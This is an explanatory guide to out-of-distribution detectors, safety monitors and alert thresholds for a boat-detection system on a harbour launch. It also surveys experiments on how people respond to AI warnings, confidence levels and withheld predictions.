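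Counting warnings can fail when only the mix of traffic changes, because every picture may still be ordinary. The developer can instead compare the features of the two batches directly, for example by pooling 400 vessels from each port and checking how often a vessel's nearest neighbour comes from the same port. This happens about half the time if the ports look alike, and about 56% of the time if they differ only in that rowing boats make up 10% of vessels in one and 40% in the other. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* measures the separation between two sets with the Henze–Penrose divergence and reports results similar to those from nearest-neighbour distances.

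Any two harbours differ in some way, such as the colour of the quay, so a large enough batch of images will nearly always reveal a difference. The developer should first compare batches from different weeks in Port A to see how much variation is normal. To avoid counting harmless differences, Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images out-of-distribution only if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. The owner mainly wants to know whether accuracy has fallen that far, but measuring it takes a silent trial.

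A batch test that uses only pictures can still give an early warning before a trial. It is little use for rare dangers, because three canoes among 400 vessels would barely change the result. It also can't help a skipper who is approaching one of the canoes.

### Altered pictures that confidence scores miss

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on pictures with large, visible alterations designed to keep the model's original, correct answer unchanged. In a pilot, five people recognised 88% of lightly altered pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The model remained correct and almost completely confident throughout. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, detectors based on confidence and energy flagged none of the altered pictures, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. The alterations had moved the model's internal features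 far from the training data without affecting its confidence.

This is good evidence that a model can be confident about an unrecognisable picture, but weaker evidence for buying a Mahalanobis detector. On a vision transformer, a different model design, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% to 50% of the altered pictures. A nearest-neighbour detector flagged none, even though it also measures distance between features. When Borji changed the alterations to also keep the features close to the training average, the Mahalanobis detector flagged none.

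Results on ordinary unfamiliar pictures are a better guide for the launch, because nobody in Port B is altering canoes to fool a detector. On photographs of house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 70% and the confidence detector 53%, a much smaller gap than on the altered pictures. The model also classified every altered picture correctly, so a detector meant to catch only the model's errors should not have flagged any of them.

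Borji also found a detector that seemed to resist deliberate evasion, but only because its threshold was set on the same pictures used to fit the detector. It raised false alarms on 77% of new, ordinary pictures.

### Detectors that ask people for labels

A fixed detector can't improve when it meets new kinds of input. Yamada and colleagues built a detector that learns from an expert's labels while in use. The expert labels every input it flags and a random sample of those it accepts, one in five in the main experiments. The sample gives an estimate of how many unfamiliar inputs the detector is accepting. Each unfamiliar input in the sample counts five times, because only a fifth of the accepted inputs are checked.

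The software then chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the estimated share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, plus a margin of error, below 5%. It also retrains the score from time to time, at first after every 100 newly found unfamiliar inputs. Until it has enough labels, no threshold qualifies, so it flags every input and people have to label them all.

As long as the kind of unfamiliar input stayed the same, the detector accepted less than 5% of the unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers switched to a kind that was harder to tell from familiar inputs, the share rose above 5% until the detector adapted. The method assumes that the labels are correct, and the researchers haven't evaluated it on changes such as noise or lower resolution, so it may not suit haze. One input in five was unfamiliar in these experiments, but in a harbour where unfamiliar boats are rare, collecting the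 first 100 could take months.

*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for hospitals that refers no more than 5% of cases to a doctor. It chooses cases that the detector only just accepts as familiar, because wrongly accepting an unfamiliar disease is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a familiar one. The doctor gives a diagnosis and the software checks whether the model learned that disease, so the doctor doesn't have to know what was in the training data. In the same way, a skipper could enter "canoe" and let the software check the developer's list of craft.

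The method stores the features of the labelled cases and uses them to adjust later scores, where a lower score means less familiar:

new score = old score + 0.08 × (δ + H).

Here δ is the new case's similarity to the closest confirmed familiar case minus its similarity to the closest confirmed unfamiliar one. If both similarities are below 0.8, H is 0. Otherwise, H is +1 if the familiar case is closer and −1 if the unfamiliar one is. For example, if the new case has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest confirmed unfamiliar case and 0.6 to the closest confirmed familiar one, δ is −0.3 and H is −1, so the score falls by 0.104.

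On four sets of medical images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar cases, the average share of unfamiliar cases accepted fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. A detector that accepts 60% of unfamiliar cases is still a weak safeguard. The accepted share fell from 51% to 22% on one set, but only from 78% to 77% on another. The chance of ranking a familiar case above an unfamiliar one rose from 75.5% to 81.9% on average. Choosing the cases at random lowered the average accepted share to 62.5%, so most of the improvement came from having labels at all. Ye and colleagues used the data sets' existing labels in place of doctors.

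### What to ask a supplier

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to state requirements for a detector as measurable rates instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". An operator can ask for rates too, along with what the detector reads and how the supplier tested it:

- Does the detector read the picture, the model's internal values or the model's output? Can it warn about a boat that the system has missed completely?
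- Which pictures did you use to set the threshold, and did you keep them separate from those used to build the detector?
- How many false warnings an hour should we expect? (If the detector checks one picture a second and flags 5% of familiar pictures, that is 180 an hour.)
- Which unfamiliar objects and conditions did you test, and what share of each did the detector catch?
- What share of the system's own errors did it catch, including errors on familiar boats?
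- Does it save its scores, so that we can compare a week in Port B with a week in Port A?
- Does the threshold change during use, and if so, who supplies the labels?

If the supplier has never tried the detector on canoes, the skipper can send the recordings and log from the silent trial. The supplier can run the detector on them and report how many canoes it flagged, and how many it flagged among the vessels the system missed.

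## What a detector's warning is worth

Suppose 1,000 vessels pass the launch in Port A, and 2% are of a kind absent from the training data. The detector catches 90% of unfamiliar vessels and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. It flags 18 of the 20 unfamiliar vessels and 49 of the 980 familiar ones, so 18 of its 67 warnings, or 27%, are right.

In Port B, perhaps 200 of every 1,000 vessels are unfamiliar. The same detector flags 180 of those 200 and 40 of the 800 familiar ones, so 180 of its 220 warnings, or 82%, are right. But it misses 20 unfamiliar vessels, compared with 2 in Port A.

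If p is the share of vessels that are unfamiliar, h the share of those that the detector catches, and a its false alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are right = h × p / (h × p + a × (1 − p)).

A supplier can measure h and a before the sale, but p depends on the harbour, so the supplier can't say in advance how often a warning will be right. The skipper can estimate p by counting local craft for a week, once the developer explains which types the training data included.

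A warning counts as "right" if the vessel is unfamiliar, even if the system detected it. If the system detects nine out of ten unfamiliar vessels, flagged or not, only 18 of the 180 right warnings in Port B concern a vessel it missed.

### False alarms at a new site

The 5% false alarm rate was measured in Port A and may not hold in Port B, where ordinary motorboats appear in haze and against a different quay. Even a small change in the inputs can raise the rate. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set detectors to a 10% false alarm rate on their training data, then ran them on new inputs of familiar kinds. The rate averaged 19.4% across 96 combinations of data and model. If 2% of vessels are unfamiliar, doubling the launch's false alarm rate to 10% would reduce the share of warnings that are correct from 27% to 16%.

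The usual remedy is to reset the threshold on harmless local pictures. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of tampered pictures with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Mild changes in brightness and contrast hardly affected the false-alarm rate, but heavy noise and pixelation raised it. Resetting the threshold on harmless pictures with the same alterations brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a detector for language models flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili inputs. Adding 20 such inputs to its reference data cut this to 7.6%.

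In both cases, somebody knew that the local examples were harmless. The 48 warnings among Port B's first 400 vessels, a rate of 12%, are harder to interpret. Perhaps about 8% of the vessels are unfamiliar and the detector works as before, or perhaps none are unfamiliar and haze has raised the false alarm rate to 12%. Resetting the threshold would be right in the second case, but in the first it would make the detector less likely to warn about canoes.

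Balachandran proves that no procedure can always distinguish these cases without labelled examples. Letting the detector learn from its own decisions can make things worse. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the examples that such detectors stored as "unfamiliar" were actually familiar. Having the skipper look through the 48 flagged pictures is safer and takes a few minutes.

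Whether a warning about a motorboat in haze is "false" depends on what the warning is for. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD* that medical detectors should be able to pick out scans from an unfamiliar machine, even when the patients are of the same kind. A model trained on little data might do badly on such scans. But Hodge and colleagues mention a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which may register high uncertainty under a black ceiling even though the ceiling has no bearing on its task. For the launch, the silent trial can show whether haze makes the system miss more boats. If it does, the warning is useful even when the boat is familiar.

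### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of monitors on their runway detector for landing aircraft. They trained the detector on 6,410 images from the 64% of images that lay inside the checkable part of the ODD, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, outlined it inaccurately or marked something else as a runway, and 20.2% of the images did so. An outline had to overlap the true one by 70%, which is stricter than the more usual 50%, so some of the errors were runways that the model had found but outlined loosely.

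Three monitors checked each image in turn: the ODD monitor checked that the aircraft was within the permitted approach, the OOD monitor checked four properties of the image, and the box monitor checked the model's internal values. The results use three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, here in simplified form:

- Safety gain is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and a monitor rejects the image.
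- Residual hazard is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and no monitor objects.
- Availability cost is the share of all images on which the model is right and a monitor rejects the image anyway.

The last two columns below are arithmetic on the other three, not figures from the paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
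|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but they did so by rejecting 40.8% of the images. The system was wrong on only about 24% of those rejected images. Its error rate was about 17.7% on accepted images, compared with 20.2% on all images, so a pilot would have little more reason to trust an accepted image than an unchecked one.

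Residual hazard falls whenever a monitor rejects more images, even if it chooses them badly. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 12.0%. The monitors cut it to 10.5%, so choosing which images to reject accounts for only about 1.5 of the 9.7 points of safety gain.

The ODD monitor's rejections are partly defensible. Outside the permitted approach, the safety case gives no reason to trust the model, so rejecting an image there is correct even if the model is right. Some of the 31.1% therefore comes from staying inside the ODD. The monitors also caught largely different errors, since their combined gain of 9.7 points is more than twice that of any single monitor. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system rejects too many good images for safety-critical use.

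These percentages may not carry over to the launch. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues warn that a monitor's results apply only to the model and operating conditions in the test. An operator can still reuse the calculation. A supplier who reports that a monitor "halves the hazard" should also report how many good images it rejects and the error rate among those it accepts.

### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images with noise, fog, extra brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor, with the last column again calculated from the others:

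| Alteration | Images with errors | Errors that the monitor missed, as a share of all images | Good images rejected, as a share of all images | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 40% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 95% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |

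The monitor removed every error under heavy noise by rejecting every image. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes this extreme as safe but poorly performing. But the aircraft is safe only if the pilot has another way to find the runway, just as the launch needs a lookout whenever its detector rejects an image.

In heavy fog, the model was still right on about 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 95% of them. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for abnormal images because these are rare in practice. That reasoning doesn't apply to Port B, where most mornings are hazy and a similar detector might warn for hours.

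Medium frosted blur is more worrying because the model's error rate almost doubled and the monitor missed about 85% of the errors. The monitor still rejected 19% of images, as before, so counting warnings alone would not have revealed the problem.

The box monitor, the most selective of the three on unaltered images, missed about 94% of the errors under heavy noise. A supplier's results in clear weather are therefore a poor guide to which monitor will work best in bad weather.

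### Setting the threshold by cost

A more sensitive threshold catches more unfamiliar vessels and causes more false alarms. To choose one, the owner needs a view on how bad each mistake is. Let q be the chance that a vessel is unfamiliar, given what the detector measured. A warning costs C_false × (1 − q) on average, and staying silent costs C_miss × q. A warning is the cheaper choice when q is above

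C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives this rule for computer security alerts. As an example of weighting, *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests treating an unnoticed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm. At that ratio, the detector should warn when q is above 1/11 (about 9%).

Most OOD detectors produce a score and not a probability, so the developer can't apply the rule directly. But the developer can compare the total cost of different settings. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 98% of unfamiliar vessels with a 20% false alarm rate. For 1,000 vessels, with a miss costing 10 and a false alarm costing 1, the totals are:

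| Harbour | Setting | Unfamiliar vessels not flagged | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port A (2% unfamiliar) | Current | 2 | 49 | 69 |
| Port A (2% unfamiliar) | More sensitive | 0.4 | 196 | 200 |
| Port B (20% unfamiliar) | Current | 20 | 40 | 240 |
| Port B (20% unfamiliar) | More sensitive | 4 | 160 | 200 |

The current setting is better in Port A, but the more sensitive setting is better in Port B, even though the detector and the costs are the same. The more sensitive setting adds about 92 false alarms for each extra unfamiliar vessel it catches in Port A, but only 7.5 in Port B. The threshold may therefore need to change when the detector moves to a new harbour.

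The harm from a miss is hard to estimate because the system may still detect an unflagged canoe, or the lookout may see it, in time to avoid a collision. If one unflagged canoe in 1,000 ended in a collision, the expected harm from a miss would be a thousandth of the harm from a collision. Removing the lookout would raise that fraction and require a more sensitive threshold. A false alarm takes a few seconds of the skipper's attention and may make the skipper less willing to heed the next warning.

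The choice between two detectors also depends on these costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares detectors of machine faults by their cost per faulty period. Its proposed detector beat one close rival only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed faulty period, so an owner who cares much more about misses would do better with the rival.

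Developers often skip this calculation and allow 5% false alarms, as *SABRE* (2026) does in some configurations. One reason, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, is that weighing false alarms against misses requires examples of unfamiliar data. For example, a developer with no pictures of canoes can't calculate how many canoes a threshold will miss.

The owner can then set a limit on false warnings per hour. If 40 familiar vessels pass each hour and the skipper can tolerate two false warnings, the detector can wrongly flag at most 5% of those vessels. A detector that checks a picture every second can wrongly flag only 2 in 3,600, or about 0.06% of pictures. A small percentage can therefore be misleading. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a driving aid that listens for hidden hazards gave 262 false alarms an hour with a 5% limit per time window, and 58 with a 1% limit. These rates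 are rough because the test used only about six minutes of hazard-free sound.

### Who should set the threshold

Experiments suggest that people are bad at setting a warning system's sensitivity, so putting a sensitivity dial on the launch may not help, even though the skipper knows the harbour and has to live with the false alarms. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to sort simulated products into intact and faulty with the help of a warning light. The students could adjust the light's threshold and knew both the fault rate and the penalty for each kind of mistake.

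One group could also see how likely a warning, or its absence, was to be right at each setting. A second group saw the share of faults detected and the false alarm rate, and a third saw no extra information. On average, the groups lost 8.7, 9.9 and 11.8 points per product, but only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant. The first group responded well to changes in the fault rate, but all three moved the threshold too little when the costs changed. Many students said they aimed for about 95% confidence in one kind of answer and 85% in the other. A second experiment, with 57 students, gave similar results.

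A skipper would have a harder task, because nobody knows the exact share of unfamiliar vessels or how much harm missing one would do. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot find the best setting because the necessary information is hard to collect and they react strongly to false alarms. After five false warnings in a morning, a skipper has an obvious reason to turn the sensitivity down, but no similar reason to turn it up, because nobody noticed the canoes that the detector missed.

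It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The owner decides how many false warnings to accept for each extra canoe detected, ideally with the harbour master speaking for the fishermen, who bear most of the risk. The skipper reports the local mix of craft. The developer calculates the threshold and should state the result in terms the owner can check, such as "about 82 of every 100 warnings will be right, and 20 of every 200 unfamiliar boats will pass without one". If the season changes the mix, they should repeat the calculation.

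### What silence shows

In the worked example, a vessel that triggers no warning has a 0.2% chance of being unfamiliar in Port A (2 of 933), down from 2% before the detector checked it, and a 2.6% chance in Port B (20 of 780), down from 20%. The lack of a warning is evidence that a vessel is familiar only because the example assumes that the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar vessels. If the detector hasn't been tested on canoes, nobody knows how much the lack of a warning reduces the chance that a vessel is a canoe.

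Small differences are especially hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors on sets of pictures close to the training data. Most of them ranked a shifted picture above a familiar one only 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They did better on larger differences, but detectors can miss those too. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on pictures from an industrial sorting machine, with foods such as almonds and wheat as the familiar objects. They conclude that reliable detection remains unsolved even for unfamiliar objects as different from food as glass and stones. The skipper shouldn't assume that a detector will notice a canoe just because it looks odd to a person.

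Haze can make both a detector's warnings and its lack of warnings uninformative. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on familiar and unfamiliar photographs altered with the same severe noise, blur or weather effects. On one large set of photographs, detectors that relied on statistics from the training data did no better than about chance. If that happened in Port B, the detector would flag hazy motorboats as often as hazy canoes, and 20% of the vessels it flagged would be unfamiliar, the same share as among those it didn't flag. The paper's own detector, which keeps adjusting to recent inputs, did much better, but half of the inputs in the main tests were unfamiliar, a far larger share than most harbours would have.

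Nor does silence rule out mistakes on things that look familiar, such as the fishing rafts and the grey inflatables.

A detector also gives no warning when it has stopped working. Once the developer has confirmed that a brightly patterned cloth should trigger a warning, the skipper can hold one in front of the lens before each trip and check that the light comes on. This test shows that the detector is running, but not that it would respond to a canoe.

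## How people respond to warnings and confidence levels

When the launch's detector flags a canoe, the warning protects the people in the canoe only if the skipper responds. A skipper can misuse the system through over-reliance, which means following it when it is wrong, such as by assuming the channel is clear because the screen shows no warning. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, or rejecting the system when it is right, such as by ignoring a warning light because it has come on too often.

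Researchers measure how people respond to warnings and confidence levels by giving them advice of known quality and recording when they follow it. Most participants in these experiments were volunteers looking at pictures or puzzles on a screen, with little at stake. A few experiments used doctors working in their own field.

### Doubtful answers in yellow borders

In these experiments, the closest equivalent to an OOD warning is an image classifier that marks its low-confidence answers. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues have tested how people without ML expertise oversee one. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) showed 130 online volunteers 15 animal pictures at a time, each with the classifier's label. A picture had a green border if the classifier was at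 least 80% confident in its label and a yellow border otherwise. The volunteers had 18 seconds to correct any wrong labels, and each label still wrong at the end cost them 25 cents of a five-dollar bonus.

In every set of 15, the classifier got five animals wrong, and all five had yellow borders. One group saw only cats and dogs, so the errors were cats labelled as dogs or the reverse. For the other group, the five misclassified animals were squirrels and other small mammals, which the classifier had never been trained to recognise, so the yellow border worked like an out-of-distribution (OOD) warning.

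The squirrel group rated their understanding of the classifier higher, at 3.18 on a five-point scale against 2.85 in the other group. They corrected errors about half a second sooner but corrected fewer of them, an average of 4.25 out of 5 against 4.57. They were no more willing to rely on the classifier. Harris and colleagues suggest that such a clear pattern may have made people complacent, but they call the difference small and possibly spurious. The two groups also corrected different pictures, which may not have been equally easy.

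Every volunteer saw the borders, so this experiment can't show whether borders help. An earlier comparison, which Harris and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing that. People worked with one classifier whose confidence dropped on unfamiliar pictures and another that was confident about everything. They performed better and decided faster with the first.

Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, varied accuracy and confidence separately. In most cases, the worst pairing was low accuracy with high confidence. People trusted such a classifier less, took longer over their decisions and performed worse. It is encouraging that they noticed the errors, but they could check the answers themselves because anyone can recognise a dog. Skippers may find errors harder to spot, because they need help most when a boat is hard to see.

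The yellow borders also marked every error and nothing else, which made them far more accurate than a real detector is likely to be. With borders that accurate, it makes sense to check only the yellow pictures, and some volunteers did. Others checked all 15 anyway, and one complained that this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". On the launch, checking every picture would be right, because the system can miss a boat without any warning. Even with perfect borders, the volunteers left between 9% and 15% of the marked errors uncorrected.

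### Unfamiliar cases with nothing to mark them

People wouldn't need warnings if they noticed unfamiliar cases themselves and relied on the system less in those cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether they do in three tasks, with 1,296 online volunteers for each. In two, people predicted from a few facts whether a defendant would break the terms of release or commit another crime. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

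The researchers trained simple models only on older defendants and longer biographies. Each volunteer then judged ten cases similar to the training data and ten that were not, such as defendants under 25, with nothing to mark which were which. Only some volunteers saw the model's predictions.

In the release task, the model was right about 68% of the time on familiar defendants, compared with 61% for people working alone. On unfamiliar defendants, the model's accuracy fell to 55%, about the same as the 56% for people working alone. People with the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar defendants and about as well on unfamiliar ones.

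People in the release task also agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was unfamiliar. Volunteers who never saw the predictions showed the same pattern in how often their own answers matched them, so at least part of the difference must come from which mistakes the model made, not from anyone noticing that a case was unfamiliar. With the biographies, volunteers who saw the predictions accepted wrong ones about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

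In the two court tasks, some volunteers could change a defendant's details on the screen and watch the prediction change, while others had a fixed display. More of the volunteers who could change the details found the model's help useful, but as a group they were no more accurate and no better at rejecting wrong predictions. A supplier's survey showing that users are satisfied is therefore weak evidence that a display helps them judge.

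In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues hypothesize that people correct an AI's predictions by similar amounts on ordinary and unusual cases, when they should correct the unusual ones more. This could explain why people may handle unfamiliar cases badly even when they know the system is imperfect. Suppose the launch's system also estimated distances, and the skipper had learned that it overestimates them by 10% for motorboats. The skipper might then make the same correction for a canoe, although nobody knows how large the system's error is for canoes.

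Showing people how unfamiliar an input is seems to affect their decisions. In the user study in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), online participants saw health predictions with a score based on how far the input departed from the training data. They trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. This is good evidence that people without ML expertise take such scores into account. It doesn't show that they make better decisions as a result, since a low score could lead someone to ignore a correct prediction of illness.

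### Why confidence levels helped in one experiment and not in another

Many systems display a confidence level with each answer instead of a warning. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Two recent experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether calibration matters to the people using the system.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. The researchers call advice well calibrated if it was right and given with high confidence or wrong and given with low confidence, and badly calibrated if those confidence levels were reversed. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after well-calibrated advice and by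 2 points after badly calibrated advice.

Bad calibration did harm both when the advice was wrong and when it was right. More people abandoned a correct answer when wrong advice came with high confidence than when it came with low confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer were much more likely to keep it than to switch. The puzzles always came in the same order, each with the same advice, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

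Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that calibrating a model had almost no effect on how people responded to its predictions. They asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, given a forecast of rain. Another 175 played loan officers, who rated each application and could revise the rating after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. Calibration cut the average gap between the predicted chances and the actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People's trust didn't change noticeably, and neither did the correlation between the predictions and their actions.

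The two experiments changed different things. In the logic puzzles, high confidence always marked right advice and low confidence wrong advice, or the reverse. Calibrating the rain forecasts moved each one by a few points and left them in much the same order, so a person who cancelled on the days with the highest forecasts would still cancel on those days. Correlation also doesn't measure every kind of error. If a model overstated every chance of rain by ten points, people who acted on its forecasts would cancel too often, but the correlation would stay the same.

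For the launch, the system's confidence most needs to be lower for the boats it gets wrong. A display that shows 95% for everything doesn't help anyone decide when to look up, even if the system is right exactly 95% of the time. The developer can check this by comparing the confidence on right and wrong answers in the silent trial's log, at least for boats that received a score.

### Changing the numbers that people see

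Nizri and colleagues did find a way to make people follow the forecasts more closely. It relies on a finding from behavioural economics that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In the usual formula, a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ set to 0.71, a survey-based value for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore moved the calibrated forecasts towards the extremes before displaying them. In both tasks, people's actions then followed the forecasts more closely than with calibration alone, which is an improvement only if the forecasts are reliable.

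An earlier result also favours exaggeration. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, suggest that people can do better when a model appears more confident than it is. This makes sense if the model is good and people underuse it. But Port B is a new site, where nobody yet knows how good the system is. The developer shouldn't exaggerate the system's confidence there, because that would also make the skipper more likely to accept its mistakes.

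*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes another apparent exception. In the experiment, 300 people made judgments before and after a phase in which they saw an AI's output. One group saw probabilities from an overly conservative AI, another saw the same AI's probabilities after recalibration, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. The improvement named in the title is in people's own calibration, so an AI that works well as a training aid in this way may still be a poor adviser to someone who is steering.

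The wording of a confidence level may matter as much as its calibration. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge whether skin marks were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right in 12 of 15 cases. One group saw no confidence level, a second saw the model's original percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar marks benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

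People switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident, but only with the frequency wording. None of the displays clearly reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence level, 12 of 24 with the original percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with frequencies. These numbers are small, and all the errors come from the same three pictures.

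One of those pictures showed a cancer that 86% of people recognised on their own, but the AI classified it as benign with 94% confidence before calibration. No wording could have solved the problem, because a misleading confidence level is easier to understand as a frequency but still misleading. Even so, frequencies are the better wording for a skipper, who should also ask which boats the figure comes from.

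### When the system withholds its answer

A system can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong and tell the user to decide alone. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that people who get no answer decide as they would without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients who were short of breath and chose treatments for up to three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They made their choices for the first three patients without AI. For the other six, about half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers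 had marked as potentially harmful.

On the conditions with potentially harmful predictions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left conditions untreated significantly more often than without AI. The increase was larger among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

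The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. They may still have taken a withheld prediction as weak evidence that the patient didn't have the condition, especially when other predictions were visible beside it. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the comparison.

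*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with about 200 online volunteers. The experiment separately varied whether the display told people that the model had deferred to them and whether it showed the model's prediction. Accuracy was 60.4% when people knew that the model had deferred and 57.4% when they didn't. It was 57.8% when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't.

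These results are compatible because the comparison groups differ. The volunteers did better than people who received no message about deferring, while the clinicians did worse in one respect than clinicians with no AI. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the type of error. For example, if a display leads a skipper to swerve needlessly around ten fewer buoys but overlook five more canoes, the skipper makes fewer errors overall even though the harbour is more dangerous.

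If the launch's screen goes blank whenever the system can't judge, the skipper may take the blank area for open water. The screen could instead show an instruction, such as "No reading here. Look for boats." Nobody has tested that wording on skippers, so the owner should watch whether crews respond to it.

The clinicians also had an unusually good filter, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A system that filtered as poorly as the runway monitors would withhold about three correct predictions for every wrong one.

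### Trained staff and wrong results

Skill in the task doesn't protect people from wrong advice. In an experiment on chest X-rays, five radiologists read the same 90 images four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had invented the results and made 12 of them wrong. Each radiologist decided whether a patient needed a follow-up scan. These are the error rates on the 12 cases:

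| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the "AI" called them normal | Unneeded scans when the "AI" called healthy patients abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

These rates come from only four cancers and eight healthy patients, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the rise in missed cancers is large and appeared with every display. The radiologists missed fewer cancers when suspicious areas had a box around them, even though the missed ones had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for the images without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped.

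Keeping the AI's results on file may also discourage people from disagreeing with them. The radiologists ordered more unneeded scans when they expected the results to be kept, although the difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. An owner who logs every time a skipper overrides the launch's system should make clear that overrides won't be held against the skipper.

More experienced people seem to defer to the system less often. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) tested an AI that reads images of the retina. When the AI's top prediction disagreed with their preliminary decisions, trainees changed 75.4% of those decisions and experts changed 42.6%. Deferring less isn't always an advantage. Among the decisions that participants kept, 19.5% were errors they could have corrected by accepting the AI's suggestion, and only 3.5% were cases where they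 rightly resisted a wrong one.

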